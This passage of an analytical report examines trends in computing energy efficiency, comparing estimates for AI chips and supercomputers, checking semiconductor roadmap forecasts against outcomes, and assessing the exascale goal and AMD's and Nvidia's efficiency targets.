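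LineShine, the Chinese system that has led the TOP500 since June 2026, compares better with American machines in 64-bit arithmetic than in the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI. It has no GPUs and achieves about 52 GFLOPS per watt in 64-bit arithmetic, according to Jon Peddie Research, compared with 61 for El Capitan, the American system it displaced. On a benchmark that also uses lower precision, LineShine runs only 3.6 times as fast as on the 64-bit test, while American machines with accelerators run more than nine times as fast. LineShine is therefore about 15% less efficient than El Capitan in 64-bit arithmetic and, if each machine draws similar power on both tests, only about a third as efficient at work resembling AI.

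Size also affects which system tops the Green500. KAIROS, which leads the list, draws only 46 kilowatts, and larger systems tend to be slightly less efficient than small ones of the same design. Portage and El Capitan are the same model of computer with the same AMD chips, but Portage draws 370 kilowatts and El Capitan about 30 megawatts. TOP500 reports 66.3 GFLOPS per watt for Portage and 60.9 for El Capitan, a difference of 8% for an 80-fold increase in power. Frontier AI data centers are larger still, so a small system's record overstates what they would achieve on the same test.

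Finally, owners submit results to the Green500 voluntarily, with almost no independent checks, and companies that gain nothing from publicity can stay off the list. The list is good evidence about scientific computers up to 2023, but its recent flat stretch is weak evidence about AI hardware.

### Four estimates for AI hardware

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 chips that researchers had used in machine learning, released from 2010 to 2023. It measured efficiency as each chip's FP32 speed on ordinary cores divided by its rated power. Efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 3.3 years. In a separate set of 1,948 GPUs of all kinds, released from 2006 to 2021, it doubled every 2.7 years.

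A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of leading GPUs and Google's AI chips had grown 40% a year, doubling about every two years. It compared the best chips by their 16-bit speed on tensor cores. On that basis, Meta's MTIA chip was up to 50% more efficient than the H100, at 2.1e12 FLOP per joule compared with 1.4e12.

Pilz and colleagues measured the efficiency of whole data centers. They selected 57 AI supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit speed by its peak power, including cooling and electrical losses, and found that this ratio grew 34% a year, with a 90% interval from 25% to 43%.

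Most of this growth came in steps, as owners moved from Nvidia's V100 to the A100 and then the H100. Better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year and can add little more, because facility overhead was already small. Where owners had not published a system's power use, the researchers estimated it from the chips' rated power, assuming that chips always use the same share of a system's power. These estimates therefore cannot capture efficiency gains in networking or other components. The study also shares chip data and several authors with Epoch AI, so its agreement with other Epoch AI estimates is not independent confirmation.

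MIT FutureTech found the fastest growth in efficiency, 55.4% a year, or a doubling every 1.57 years. It collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and selected the top performer of each year, 18 chips in all. The 16-bit speed of these chips grew by 68.7% a year and their rated power by 8.6%. Dividing 1.687 by 1.086 gives the annual growth in efficiency.

The doubling time matches the one in Koomey's 2011 paper to two decimal places, but this doesn't show that Koomey's law has resumed. The earlier figure averages many generations of improvement over six decades, while the new one depends heavily on a single change in chip design.

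All four estimates rely on manufacturers' stated figures for speed and power. Manufacturers quote speeds at a clock frequency that a chip can sustain only briefly, and each company sets its own safety margin for rated power. A constant bias would leave the growth rate unchanged, but comparisons between individual chips are less reliable, particularly when the chips come from different companies.

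### The effect of tensor cores and lower precision

Nvidia's data center GPUs could not perform 16-bit arithmetic directly before 2016. Software had to emulate it on 32-bit circuits, so for those years MIT FutureTech uses a chip's 32-bit speed as the chip's 16-bit speed. Nvidia added 16-bit support to its ordinary cores in 2016 and introduced tensor cores in 2017. Together, these changes raised 16-bit speed by roughly an order of magnitude.

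In Epoch AI's 2023 study, chips that support 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores run it, on average, about eight times as fast as they run FP32 on ordinary cores. For the H100, the speedup is about 15 times. These gains come partly from using numbers with fewer bits and partly from circuits designed for matrix multiplication, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two. If power use stays the same, an eightfold speedup equals nine years of progress at Epoch AI's FP32 rate of one doubling every three years.

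Epoch AI's FP32 trend follows ordinary cores at a fixed precision, so it excludes this jump, which MIT FutureTech's trend includes. A jump in the middle of a series makes the fitted line steeper, even if growth before and after it is much slower. Suppose efficiency grows by 29% a year from 2007 to 2025, plus one tenfold jump around 2016. A line fitted to one chip per year would show growth of about 55% a year, almost exactly the published figure.

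Comparing the first and last chips in the series supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's C870 of 2007 performed about 2e9 FLOP per joule and the B300 performs about 2e12, a thousandfold gain over 18 years, or 47% a year. Removing a factor of ten for the jump leaves a hundredfold gain, or 29% a year. That may remove slightly too much, since chips would have improved somewhat in 2016 and 2017 anyway.

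Comparing only chips that have tensor cores avoids the problem. Nvidia rates the V100 of 2017 at 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 300 watts, or 0.42 trillion FLOP per joule. The B200 of 2024 reaches 2.25 trillion, a 5.4-fold gain in seven years, or 27% a year. Ending the comparison with the B300 instead gives 22% a year.

With precision and circuit type held fixed, efficiency usually grows by about 25% to 30% a year. Koomey's rate for general-purpose computers after 2000 and the Green500's rate up to 2023 are only slightly higher, at 31%. This agreement is some evidence for the range, because the records cover different machines and very different kinds of arithmetic. But it does not show that all hardware naturally improves at this rate. Nearly all of the machines relied on the same few chip manufacturers, and even the fixed-precision gains include some design changes that engineers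 cannot repeat.

### Should one trend include both kinds of core?

MIT FutureTech criticizes Epoch AI's analyses for giving unusual chips too much weight, because they cover about 170 devices, many of which AI developers seldom use. It also objects that they track ordinary cores and tensor cores separately. The two kinds of core share limited space on a chip, and Nvidia has removed some ordinary 64-bit cores to make room for more tensor cores, so MIT FutureTech argues that a single trend should follow whichever is faster. These choices greatly affect the estimated growth rate. MIT FutureTech finds that speed per chip in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year across all its GPUs, while Epoch AI finds 36%.

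The combined trend seems to describe accurately what Nvidia's customers received. Someone training a neural network in 2017 could switch from ordinary cores to tensor cores and benefit from the whole jump. An FP32 trend on ordinary cores misses most of the improvement in AI hardware over that period, and it describes circuits that now do little of the work in training.

Epoch AI's separation has an advantage for forecasting because it shows how fast an established type of circuit improves, which is the part of the record most likely to continue. A forecaster who extends the combined trend assumes that designers will find another gain on the scale of tensor cores every couple of decades. That is possible, but the forecaster should state the assumption.

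The broader selection of chips is also easier to defend for frontier developers than for typical buyers. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's as well as Nvidia's. Epoch AI's database, which now has more than 180 entries, includes chips that developers have used to train notable models or that are clearly designed for machine learning. This brings in some obscure hardware, but a record of Nvidia chips alone would miss much of what frontier developers use.

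MIT FutureTech's researchers doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because much of it came from steps that may soon yield less, such as lowering precision and combining several pieces of silicon in one GPU.

### Huang's law and the limits of precision

Nvidia goes further in measuring its own progress, by letting precision fall throughout. "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, refers to the rapid growth in the peak AI speed of Nvidia's GPUs. In a 2024 presentation, Huang reported a thousandfold gain over eight years, which is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

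The comparison runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, to the B200, at 20,000 trillion FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity for another two. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold. That still includes the introduction of tensor cores and, because Huang's law measures speed and not efficiency, the effect of higher power use.

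Extending Huang's law for another ten years would multiply speed by almost 6,000. MIT FutureTech considers such an extrapolation certainly incorrect because the number of bits cannot keep falling. Only a few halvings remain, and how many are useful depends on whether developers can train and run models accurately at such low precision, which cannot be determined from chip specifications.

Lowering precision also may not speed up every AI task proportionally. Chips must fetch numbers from memory before multiplying them, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. In MIT FutureTech's series of top chips, the amount of data a chip can move per joule grew by only 19.4% a year, doubling every 3.9 years. Some uses of AI, such as generating text for a few users at a time, depend more on this data movement than on peak FLOP/s. Lower precision helps these uses because each number takes up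 less memory. But for work limited by memory, a forecast based on FLOP per joule will be too optimistic unless precision keeps falling or software improvements reduce the amount of data moved.

### Ten years at each rate

Small differences in annual growth become large over a decade, as the published rates show.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
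| Epoch AI: AI chips in FP32 on ordinary cores | 26% | 3.0 years | 10 times |
| Koomey: general-purpose computers after 2000 | 31% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| Pilz and colleagues: leading AI supercomputers at 16 bits | 34% | 2.4 years | 19 times |
| Epoch AI: leading AI chips | 40% | About 2 years | 29 times |
| MIT FutureTech: Nvidia's top GPUs at 16 bits | 55.4% | 1.57 years | 82 times |

The uncertainty within a single estimate can be almost as large as the differences between estimates. The 90% interval from Pilz and colleagues is 25% to 43% a year, which compounds to a 9-fold to 36-fold gain over ten years.

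A fixed-precision rate of 29% a year gives a 13-fold gain over a decade. Matching the 34% rate over the same decade would take one-time improvements worth a further factor of 1.5, and matching the 40% rate would take a factor of 2.3, slightly more than halving the precision once would provide. Matching the 55.4% rate would take a factor of 6.4, which is nearly as large as the average gain from moving ordinary 32-bit work to 16-bit tensor cores. Developers who already use 8 or 4 bits have fewer such steps left.

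The rate also has to match the unit of the forecast. H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speed, so a new chip with twice the 4-bit speed of its predecessor but the same 8-bit speed counts for no more H100-equivalents, even if developers find it more useful. A forecast in H100-equivalents should therefore use a fixed-precision rate and treat any benefit from 4-bit arithmetic separately. Otherwise it will overestimate how many H100-equivalents the new chips supply.

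## Checking the semiconductor roadmaps against what happened

The chip industry's roadmaps are the best record of what its experts expected. Their forecasts of clock frequency and supply voltage were far too optimistic for more than a decade, while their forecasts of feature size were much closer.

### How the ITRS was made

The ITRS grew out of a US roadmap that began in 1992. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002) report in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* that 839 volunteer experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States contributed to the 2001 edition. Twelve international working groups wrote its chapters. Eight covered the steps in making a chip, such as design, lithography (printing the circuit patterns) and packaging. The other four covered subjects that affect several steps, such as measurement and defects.

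Each group filled in tables of what its technology would have to achieve each year. Kahng (2013), in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, explains that the horizon was 15 years because it takes that long to identify a new technology and make it ready for production. Colors in the tables showed how close the industry was to meeting each requirement, and a requirement with no known solution was called a "red brick".

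The groups relied on one another's numbers. The design group, which Kahng co-chaired, set the clock frequency, and device specialists used it to work out how fast transistors would have to switch.

The roadmap started from the premise that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by 25% a year. Allan and colleagues write that it was meant to identify the technical capabilities the industry needed to develop to keep following Moore's law. This matters for judging the forecasts, because what the industry needed to develop may differ from what it would probably achieve.

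### Clock frequency, edition by edition

Before 2001, the roadmap assumed that maximum clock frequency would keep doubling with each generation of chips, as it had while designers were dividing the work into ever shorter steps. With a new generation every two years, that meant growth of about 41% a year.

By 2001, the steps could not get much shorter, because a clock cycle was approaching 12 times the delay of a basic logic gate, which the design group considered the minimum for useful work. According to Kahng, the 2001 edition therefore projected that frequency would rise only as fast as transistor speed, or 17% a year. In the edition's table, however, frequency rises 32% a year from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 5.2 GHz in 2005 before growth slows to 17%, and it reaches 28.8 GHz in 2016.

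In 2007, the group accepted that buyers would not tolerate chips that used more than about 130 watts, and it cut the growth rate for clock frequency to 8% a year. Device specialists could then lower their target for annual growth in transistor speed from 17% to 13%, which made leakage easier to control. Between 2009 and 2011, they found that even 13% would cause too much leakage, and the group cut clock frequency growth again, to 4% a year.

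The best available figure for actual clock speeds is a correction made in the roadmap's 2013 edition. Chan, Kahng and colleagues (2014), in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, set the maximum frequency of server processors at 5.5 GHz, based on published data for leading products. Frequency has hardly changed since. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020) puts the ceiling at 5 to 6 GHz for chips that stay within 120 to 130 watts.

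The table below compares the forecasts for 2006 with 4.7 GHz, the 2007 edition's starting value, and all other forecasts with 5.5 GHz. The first row extends the old doubling rule from the 2001 frequency.

| Edition | Assumed growth per year | Forecast after 5 years | Error | Forecast after 10 years | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule used before 2001 | 41% | 9.5 GHz in 2006 | 2.0 times | 54 GHz in 2011 | 9.8 times |
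| 2001 | 32% until 2005, then 17% | 5.6 GHz in 2006 | 1.2 times | 13.7 GHz in 2011 | 2.5 times |
| 2007 | 8% | 6.9 GHz in 2012 | 1.3 times | 10.1 GHz in 2017 | 1.8 times |
| 2011 | 4% | 8.3 GHz in 2016 | 1.5 times | 10.0 GHz in 2021 | 1.8 times |
| 2013 | 4% | 6.7 GHz in 2018 | 1.2 times | 8.1 GHz in 2023 | 1.5 times |

Some of these values are interpolated or extended at the stated growth rate. Using 5 or 6 GHz as the actual speed would change most of the errors by about 10%. The comparison also favors the roadmaps, because it uses the fastest processors on the market and most were slower.

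The design group cut its forecast growth rate by about half at each revision, but this was not enough because actual growth had fallen nearly to zero. By 2016, the 2001 forecast was about five times too high.

The 2011 edition also had the wrong starting point. Its forecast for 2013, only two years ahead, was 7.34 GHz, which was a third too high. Working back at 4% a year gives 6.8 GHz for 2011, well above what the fastest products reached two years later. Checking the processors on sale in 2011 would have revealed most of this error.

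The errors went in both directions. For chips in phones and tablets, the 2011 edition forecast a maximum clock speed of 1.37 GHz in 2013, which Chan and colleagues had to raise to 2.0 GHz. The phone market was growing quickly, and chip designers still had room to increase clock speeds.

### Supply voltage

Voltage matters more for efficiency than clock frequency does, because the energy of each switch is proportional to the square of the voltage. The 2001 edition projected that the supply voltage of high-performance chips would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.9 in 2006, 0.6 in 2010 and 0.4 in 2016.

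The near-term values were about right. The edition gave 1.0 volt for 2004, and Horowitz and colleagues reported 1 to 1.2 volts for chips of that generation. The later values depended on voltage continuing to fall at least as fast as before. Allan and colleagues note that each generation had historically run at about 0.85 times the voltage of the one before. Their table implies a ratio of 0.82 per generation over five generations, when the decline was about to stall.

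A rough estimate of the error assumes that processors stayed at 1 volt. The voltage forecast would then be too low by a factor of 1.1 after five years and 1.8 after ten, and the forecast for energy per switch would be too low by factors of 1.2 and 3.1. This probably overstates the errors somewhat, because voltage kept falling slowly. The roadmap's 2007 edition sharply raised the voltage projections and also lowered the clock forecast.

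These errors did not carry over fully to the efficiency of whole computers. The 2001 edition forecast that feature size would fall from 130 to 22 nm by 2016, which would reduce capacitance about 5.9-fold. The forecast drop in voltage would cut energy per switch by another factor of 7.6. Together, these changes imply a 45-fold fall in energy per switch over 15 years, or efficiency growth of 29% a year. Without any drop in voltage, efficiency would grow 13% a year.

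Koomey measured efficiency growth of 31% a year for general-purpose computers after 2000, very close to what the mistaken voltage forecast implied. The agreement is largely luck, because designers found other ways to save energy that happened to replace most of the savings the lower voltage would have provided. A forecaster who had corrected only the voltage error in 2001 would have been much too pessimistic about efficiency.

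### What the roadmaps got right

The written chapters were more accurate than the tables. The 2001 edition explained that frequency could not keep doubling because clock cycles had a minimum length, each additional pipeline step added overhead, the limits of affordable cooling discouraged very deep pipelines, and wires were getting slower relative to transistors.

Allan and colleagues also warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 25-fold by the end of the roadmap. This was good reason to doubt the same edition's forecast of 28.8 GHz.

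The roadmaps also correctly predicted the main responses, which were to put several processor cores on one chip and to shift work from general-purpose cores to specialized circuits. They described these circuits as up to 10,000 times more power-efficient.

The roadmaps also did fairly well at identifying new transistor technologies. The 2020 edition of the IRDS points out that the 1998 roadmap described strained silicon, a new gate insulator with a metal gate, and fin-shaped transistors. Manufacturers introduced these in 2003, 2007 and 2011, so companies had several years to prepare for each change. Those dates are on public record, although the IRDS has an interest in presenting its predecessor favorably.

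Warnings could also be exaggerated. According to Kahng, the 2001 design chapter projected that by about 2012 only 2% to 6% of a chip's logic could be switched on at once. Ten years later, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues projected that 79% of a chip could be active at 22 nm, the generation that arrived around 2012. The 2001 figure is best read as what would happen if designers did nothing about power.

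### Feature size and density

Roadmaps measure feature size mainly by half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighboring metal lines in the densest layer of wiring. The 2001 edition forecast a half-pitch of 32 nm for processors in 2013. When Chan and colleagues checked real chips for the 2013 edition, they reset the value for that year to 40 nm. The 2001 edition's half-pitch forecast was therefore too small by a factor of 1.25, while its clock speed forecast for the same year was 3.5 times too high.

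The more recent forecast, from the 2011 edition, was worse. It gave 27 nm for 2013, which was off by a factor of 1.5 after two years. Roadmap authors had made their projections more aggressive during a period of fast progress and were late to notice that it had ended. They had also been too cautious in the past. In 1999, they expected processors to catch up with memory chips in half-pitch in 2015, and two years later they changed the date to 2004.

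The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on half-pitch and on the space designers need for margins and connections. Chan and colleagues found that transistor density had grown by a factor of only 1.6 per generation since 2008, compared with the factor of 2 in the roadmap. With a generation every two years, a forecast of doubling each generation would give 1.7 times the actual density after five years and 3 times after ten. The density forecast was therefore more accurate than the old clock rule, but still far from reliable over a decade.

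Manufacturers partly made up for lower density with larger chips. The roadmap had assumed that server processors would stay at 260 square millimeters, but Kahng reports that they reached about 530 by 2012 or 2013. Larger chips provide more transistors without making any of them more efficient, so transistor counts are a poor guide to operations per joule.

The names of chip generations are an even worse guide. Chips that manufacturers called "5 nm" in 2020 had a half-pitch of 18 nm, according to the IRDS. By then, companies chose each name by multiplying the previous one by 0.7, whatever the actual dimensions. Forecasters who compare generations therefore need to use the physical pitches.

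### Targets and predictions

The forecasts lagged behind events partly because they also served as targets. Kahng records in a footnote that product frequencies were already visibly flattening in 2007, when the design group chose 8% growth. The group rejected a model with no growth because members felt it would stall innovation in devices and circuits that other semiconductor products needed. Device specialists took their own targets from the clock forecast, so a flat forecast would have removed a reason to develop faster transistors.

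However, 8% growth would have pushed chips past the power limit that the group had just accepted. To keep power flat, the group assumed that designers would reduce switching activity by 5% a year, a reduction Kahng calls "magic, design-based". The 2013 edition made a similar adjustment for density. Real chips had fallen short of the old trend, so it added a factor for better design that would shrink chip area by 7% a year until 2019. Chan and colleagues presented this as something the industry urgently needed to pursue, not as a trend they had observed.

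Funding was another reason to keep the numbers ambitious. Government agencies and industry consortia used the roadmap to set research priorities, and Kahng writes that the design group put the interests of its own industry and research community first. A large gap between requirements and known solutions helped justify research spending.

The roadmaps also relied on poor data, because companies did not want to share information about their newest chips. Kahng complains that students at his university had to "predict" designs that companies had already developed. For the 2013 edition, the analysis firm Chipworks provided detailed reports on the physical structure of recent chips. These reports probably explain why that edition corrected so many values at once.

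While studying the end of Dennard scaling, Sebastian Nickel compared successive editions of the roadmap and noticed that the forecasts for clock frequency and voltage changed sharply in 2007. Nickel emailed several industry insiders to ask whether the roadmap's authors had earlier failed to foresee the slowdown, or had simply kept ambitious targets until they had to admit defeat.

Most of those who replied discussed the technical causes of the slowdown. Only Robert Dennard, lead author of the 1974 scaling rules, addressed the question itself. He would not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but he wrote that predicting the future is difficult and that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". He also thought Texas Instruments had quit too early.

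Dennard's reply is inconclusive, but it suggests why experts would publish numbers they doubted. A company that prepares for progress that never comes wastes some research money, but one caught unprepared may lose its market. Planning for an unlikely optimistic case can therefore be sensible, as Nickel also observed. Kahng's footnote is stronger evidence, because he took part in the decision. It shows that in 2007, at least, the group knowingly published a growth rate above the trend at the time.

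Editions of the roadmap described their numbers as targets rather than predictions, especially where no solution was known. The title page of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Executive Summary* (2013) states that the document is for "technology assessment only".

### The IRDS record so far

The IRDS replaced the ITRS in 2016, and the engineering association IEEE now publishes it. Gargini (2025), the IRDS chairman, describes the roadmap as "a set of predictions" in *IRDS Industry Cooperation Update*. He says developers need to look up to five years ahead, consortia five to ten, and researchers ten to fifteen.

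The 2020 edition forecast a metal pitch of 20 nm and a gate pitch, the distance between neighboring transistor gates, of 42 nm for 2025. The roadmap of imec, a Belgian chip research center, gives a metal pitch of 22 nm for that year, according to *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*, a forum post by benb. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a gate pitch of about 48 nm for current chips and 50 nm for Intel's version. These pitches are larger than forecast by about 10% for metal and 14% to 19% for gates.

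These small errors compound in estimates of density, because multiplying the two pitches gives a rough measure of the area a transistor needs. From its own 2020 values, the IRDS forecast that this area would shrink by a factor of 2.1 in five years, but the actual factor was about 1.6. Chan and colleagues found almost the same ratio for the ITRS, where a forecast doubling turned out to be a 1.6-fold gain.

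The IRDS has also had to move its date for the end of conventional shrinking. In March 2017, Merritt's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported on an IRDS white paper that projected such shrinking would end in 2024. The 2020 edition projected that half-pitch would reach 8 nm, close to the physical limit, in 2028. In his editorial *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023), Gargini expected the industry to reach 8 nm "around the end of this decade" and wrote that there would be no room for further shrinking in two dimensions after 2031.

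Between 2017 and 2023, the expected end of scaling therefore moved back by seven years, partly because progress toward the limit was slower than planned, which left more shrinking for later. This makes the expected end date a weak basis for predicting when efficiency growth will stop, and its repeated postponement does not mean that growth has stayed fast.

As shrinking slows, manufacturers are getting more of their gains elsewhere. Gargini describes two main sources:

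- Back-side power delivery moves the wires that supply electricity to the other side of the wafer. They can be wider there, so they lose less energy, and the signal wires on the front have more space.
- Advanced packaging places several chips side by side or on top of one another.

The IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) accordingly projects that the chip area per device will shrink faster than the lines that lithography prints. In the longer term, the IRDS expects manufacturers to stack transistors in layers. Stacking has its own red brick, although the document does not use the term. The defect rate of each lithography step would have to fall about tenfold per generation, many times faster than it does now.

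### Using a roadmap in a forecast

This record suggests different uses for different parts of a roadmap.

| Roadmap forecast | Useful horizon | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Metal pitch and gate pitch | About 5 years | Expect dimensions 10% to 20% larger |
| Transistor density | About 5 years | Expect a gain of 1.6 times where the roadmap has 2 |
| New transistor types and packaging methods | About 10 years | Use them to see what is coming, and check dates against manufacturers' plans |
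| Clock frequency and supply voltage | One generation | Start from current products and assume little change |
| End of conventional shrinking | None | Treat it as a warning, not a date |

The corrections rest on only a few comparisons, so they are rules of thumb. The density correction has the best support because it fits both the ITRS after 2008 and the IRDS after 2020. Applying it to a density gain of another size means keeping about two thirds of the forecast growth on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast fourfold gain would become about 2.5-fold.

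Before applying any correction, a forecaster should compare the roadmap's value for the current year with real products. That check would have exposed much of the error in the 2011 edition. The forecaster should also check whether the roadmap's frequency, voltage and density would together exceed its power limit, and whether the roadmap relies on an unexplained design improvement to prevent this.

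These lines can help estimate how much manufacturing can contribute to the trend in operations per joule, but they can't replace a measurement of that trend. TSMC, which makes most AI chips, reports that its 2 nm generation uses 30% less power than the one before, according to Dave Lammers in Semiconductor Digest. The new generation is only 1.15 times as dense. For a chip running at the same speed, 30% less power means 1.43 times as many operations per joule. New generations now arrive about every three years, according to Tom's Hardware, so the gain is about 13% a year.

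AI chips have improved by roughly 25% to 30% a year at fixed precision. If TSMC's figure is typical, new manufacturing generations account for only about half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest has to come from better chip design, and a roadmap of transistor dimensions offers little evidence about whether it will.

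## Checking company targets, government targets and predicted limits

Government agencies, companies and individual researchers have also published forecasts of energy efficiency. AMD has met its own targets, but it chose how to measure efficiency, and its measures include gains that a forecaster should not assume will recur. Where the measure stayed fixed, efficiency grew by about 30% a year, even when a target called for twice that rate.

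### The 20-megawatt exascale goal

In 2007, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked whether engineers could build an exascale supercomputer by 2015. Such a machine performs 1e18 FLOP/s, or one exaflop/s, in 64-bit arithmetic. DARPA wanted it to draw no more than 20 megawatts (MW), which requires 50 GFLOP/s per watt. Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, led the panel that studied the question and reported in 2008.

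*Frontier* (2023), a paper on the supercomputer that eventually met the goal, explains that the 20 MW limit came from a budget. A supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, which works out to $20 million a year. A megawatt of power cost about $1 million a year, so at 20 MW a facility would spend as much on electricity as on the machine.

An exascale machine built with 2008 technology would have needed more than 600 MW, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). Reaching 20 MW by 2015 therefore required a 30-fold gain in energy efficiency in seven years, or 63% a year.

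The panel extrapolated industry roadmaps and designed several machines on paper. Kogge explained in *The Tops in Flops* (2011) that the best one would need 67 MW, even if supply voltage fell to 0.5 volts. The panel expected arithmetic to need only 5 to 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation within a decade, below the 20 that a 20 MW limit allows. But moving data between chips, boards and racks would bring the total to at least 1,000 picojoules in a conventional design.

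Across all its designs, the panel projected that an exaflop/s system would need 68 to 155 MW in 2015. This was a good forecast. The most efficient system on the Green500 in late 2013 achieved 4.5 GFLOPS per watt, so an exaflop/s at that efficiency would need 222 MW. With efficiency growing at the list's rate of 31% a year, the power needed would have fallen to about 130 MW by late 2015.

Kogge's views on later years were less consistent. In his 2009 slides, *Exascale Computing*, he expected ordinary progress to reach exascale "at best 2020ish". Two years later, he wrote that a practical exascale machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future. Other researchers still aimed for exascale but pushed back the date. The 2010 paper *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* assumed delivery in 2018, and in 2014 Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia gave the target as 2020.

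Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.102 exaflop/s on the Linpack benchmark in June 2022. According to TOP500, it drew 21.1 MW. That works out to 52.2 GFLOPS per watt, or 19.1 MW per exaflop/s, so Frontier met the efficiency goal seven years late.

Going from 600 MW to 19.1 MW in about 14 years is an improvement of 28% a year. A forecaster in 2008 who assumed efficiency would double every 2.6 years would have expected the goal to be met in 2021, or in 2016 using the older doubling time of 1.6 years. The US Department of Energy (DOE) spent more than $300 million on research at six companies to make the goal achievable. Since progress only matched the general trend, this money may have helped to sustain the trend, but there is little sign that it produced faster growth.

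Frontier met a narrower goal than the panel set. The panel wanted about 1,000 times the memory and storage of the first petascale machines, which reached 1e15 FLOP/s in 2008. DOE dropped this requirement because of the cost, even with a budget of $400 million to $600 million. The power figure also applies only to the benchmark run. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* (2022) reports that Frontier draws 29 MW at peak utilization.

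Linpack is also an easy test for these machines. Kogge and William Dally, who had designed the 67 MW machine, argued in 2022 for judging Frontier by the HPCG benchmark, which depends much more on moving data. No computer is close to exascale on HPCG. El Capitan, a later American system, runs at 1.809 exaflop/s on Linpack but only 0.017 exaflop/s on HPCG, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

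### AMD's targets and its choice of measure

In April 2015, Koomey and Naffziger used AMD's product plans to forecast efficiency through 2020. They expected peak efficiency to keep doubling every 2.7 years (Koomey 2015, *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”, is in IEEE Spectrum this month*). They expected typical-use efficiency, which improves when idle power falls, to double about every 1.5 years on average from 2008 to 2020.

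Their later data, which end in 2016, show doubling times of 2.9 years for the peak efficiency of servers and 1.7 years for the typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebooks, both slightly slower than forecast. The best Green500 result doubled every 2.6 years from 2013 to 2023, so the peak forecast seems to have held. However, that forecast covered only five years and extended a rate they had just measured, and Naffziger worked at AMD.

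AMD had set a more ambitious target in 2014, known as 25x20, to raise the typical-use efficiency of its mobile processors 25-fold by 2020. It reports a gain of 31.7-fold. If peak efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, it rose only 4.7-fold in those six years. The remaining factor of nearly seven would have come from changes that help a mostly idle laptop, such as lower standby power. AI data centers are rarely idle, so they would benefit little from such changes.

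The next target, 30x25, covered AI training and scientific computing. AMD promised a 30-fold gain from 2020 to 2025, and its *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* reports a 38-fold gain, or 107% a year. Even the fastest published trend for AI chips, 55.4% a year, would give only a ninefold gain in five years.

AMD calculated the result as follows:

1. It measured the speed of a server node with one ordinary processor and four GPUs, using 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing and lower precision for AI training.
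2. It divided each speed by the node's rated power and adjusted for idle time and data center overhead.
3. It combined the two gains, weighting them by how much electricity it expected each kind of node to use worldwide.

AI training received 87% of the weight in the final calculation. AMD updated the weights every year, and the growth of AI shifted them toward training. The shift is reasonable for estimating worldwide energy savings, but it means the final score does not measure a fixed mix of work.

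Replacing the MI50 chip with the MI100 brought a 3.9-fold gain in the first year alone. Much of this gain was a one-time change, because the MI100 was AMD's first chip with circuits similar to Nvidia's tensor cores.

The Green500 allows a partial check of AMD's index at fixed precision. The index doubled between 2022, when it used the MI250, and 2023, when it used the MI300A. In June 2022, the best system with the closely related MI250X achieved 62.7 GFLOPS per watt in 64-bit arithmetic. According to TOP500, the best MI300A system on the June 2026 list achieved 66.5, a 6% improvement. Both results can be correct because 64-bit work has little weight in AMD's index.

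AMD's current target is a 20-fold gain in the efficiency of whole racks from 2024 to 2030, or 65% a year. AMD (2026) estimates that it achieved a fourfold gain by mid-2026, ahead of the threefold gain it had planned. The estimate relies partly on modeled performance for the newest chip, the MI455X.

This measure is better suited to AI than the older ones because it uses sustained speed instead of peak speed and includes memory and networking. But AMD assumes that precision will fall. For running models, it assumes the share of operations in 16-bit arithmetic drops from 66% in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while the 4-bit share rises from zero to 40%. If each halving of precision doubles speed, this change would make the same chip 1.75 times as fast at arithmetic. For training, AMD assumes a smaller shift, which would make the chip 1.18 times as fast.

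AMD also expects two of its 2030 racks to replace 570 racks from 2024, although the energy saving is only 20-fold. Each new rack would therefore draw about 14 times as much power as an old one. A forecaster who used the number of racks to estimate the efficiency gain would overestimate it by the same factor.

AMD's estimate of the industry's past progress may be the most useful number in its announcement. AMD describes its 20-fold target as almost three times what the trend from 2018 to 2025 would provide. This implies that the trend would provide about a sevenfold gain in six years, or 38% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 40% for leading AI chips.

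### Nvidia's claims for Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100, and includes the B200 and GB200. When Nvidia announced it in March 2024, the company said a rack of 72 Blackwell chips could run large language models with as little as one twenty-fifth of the energy H100s needed.

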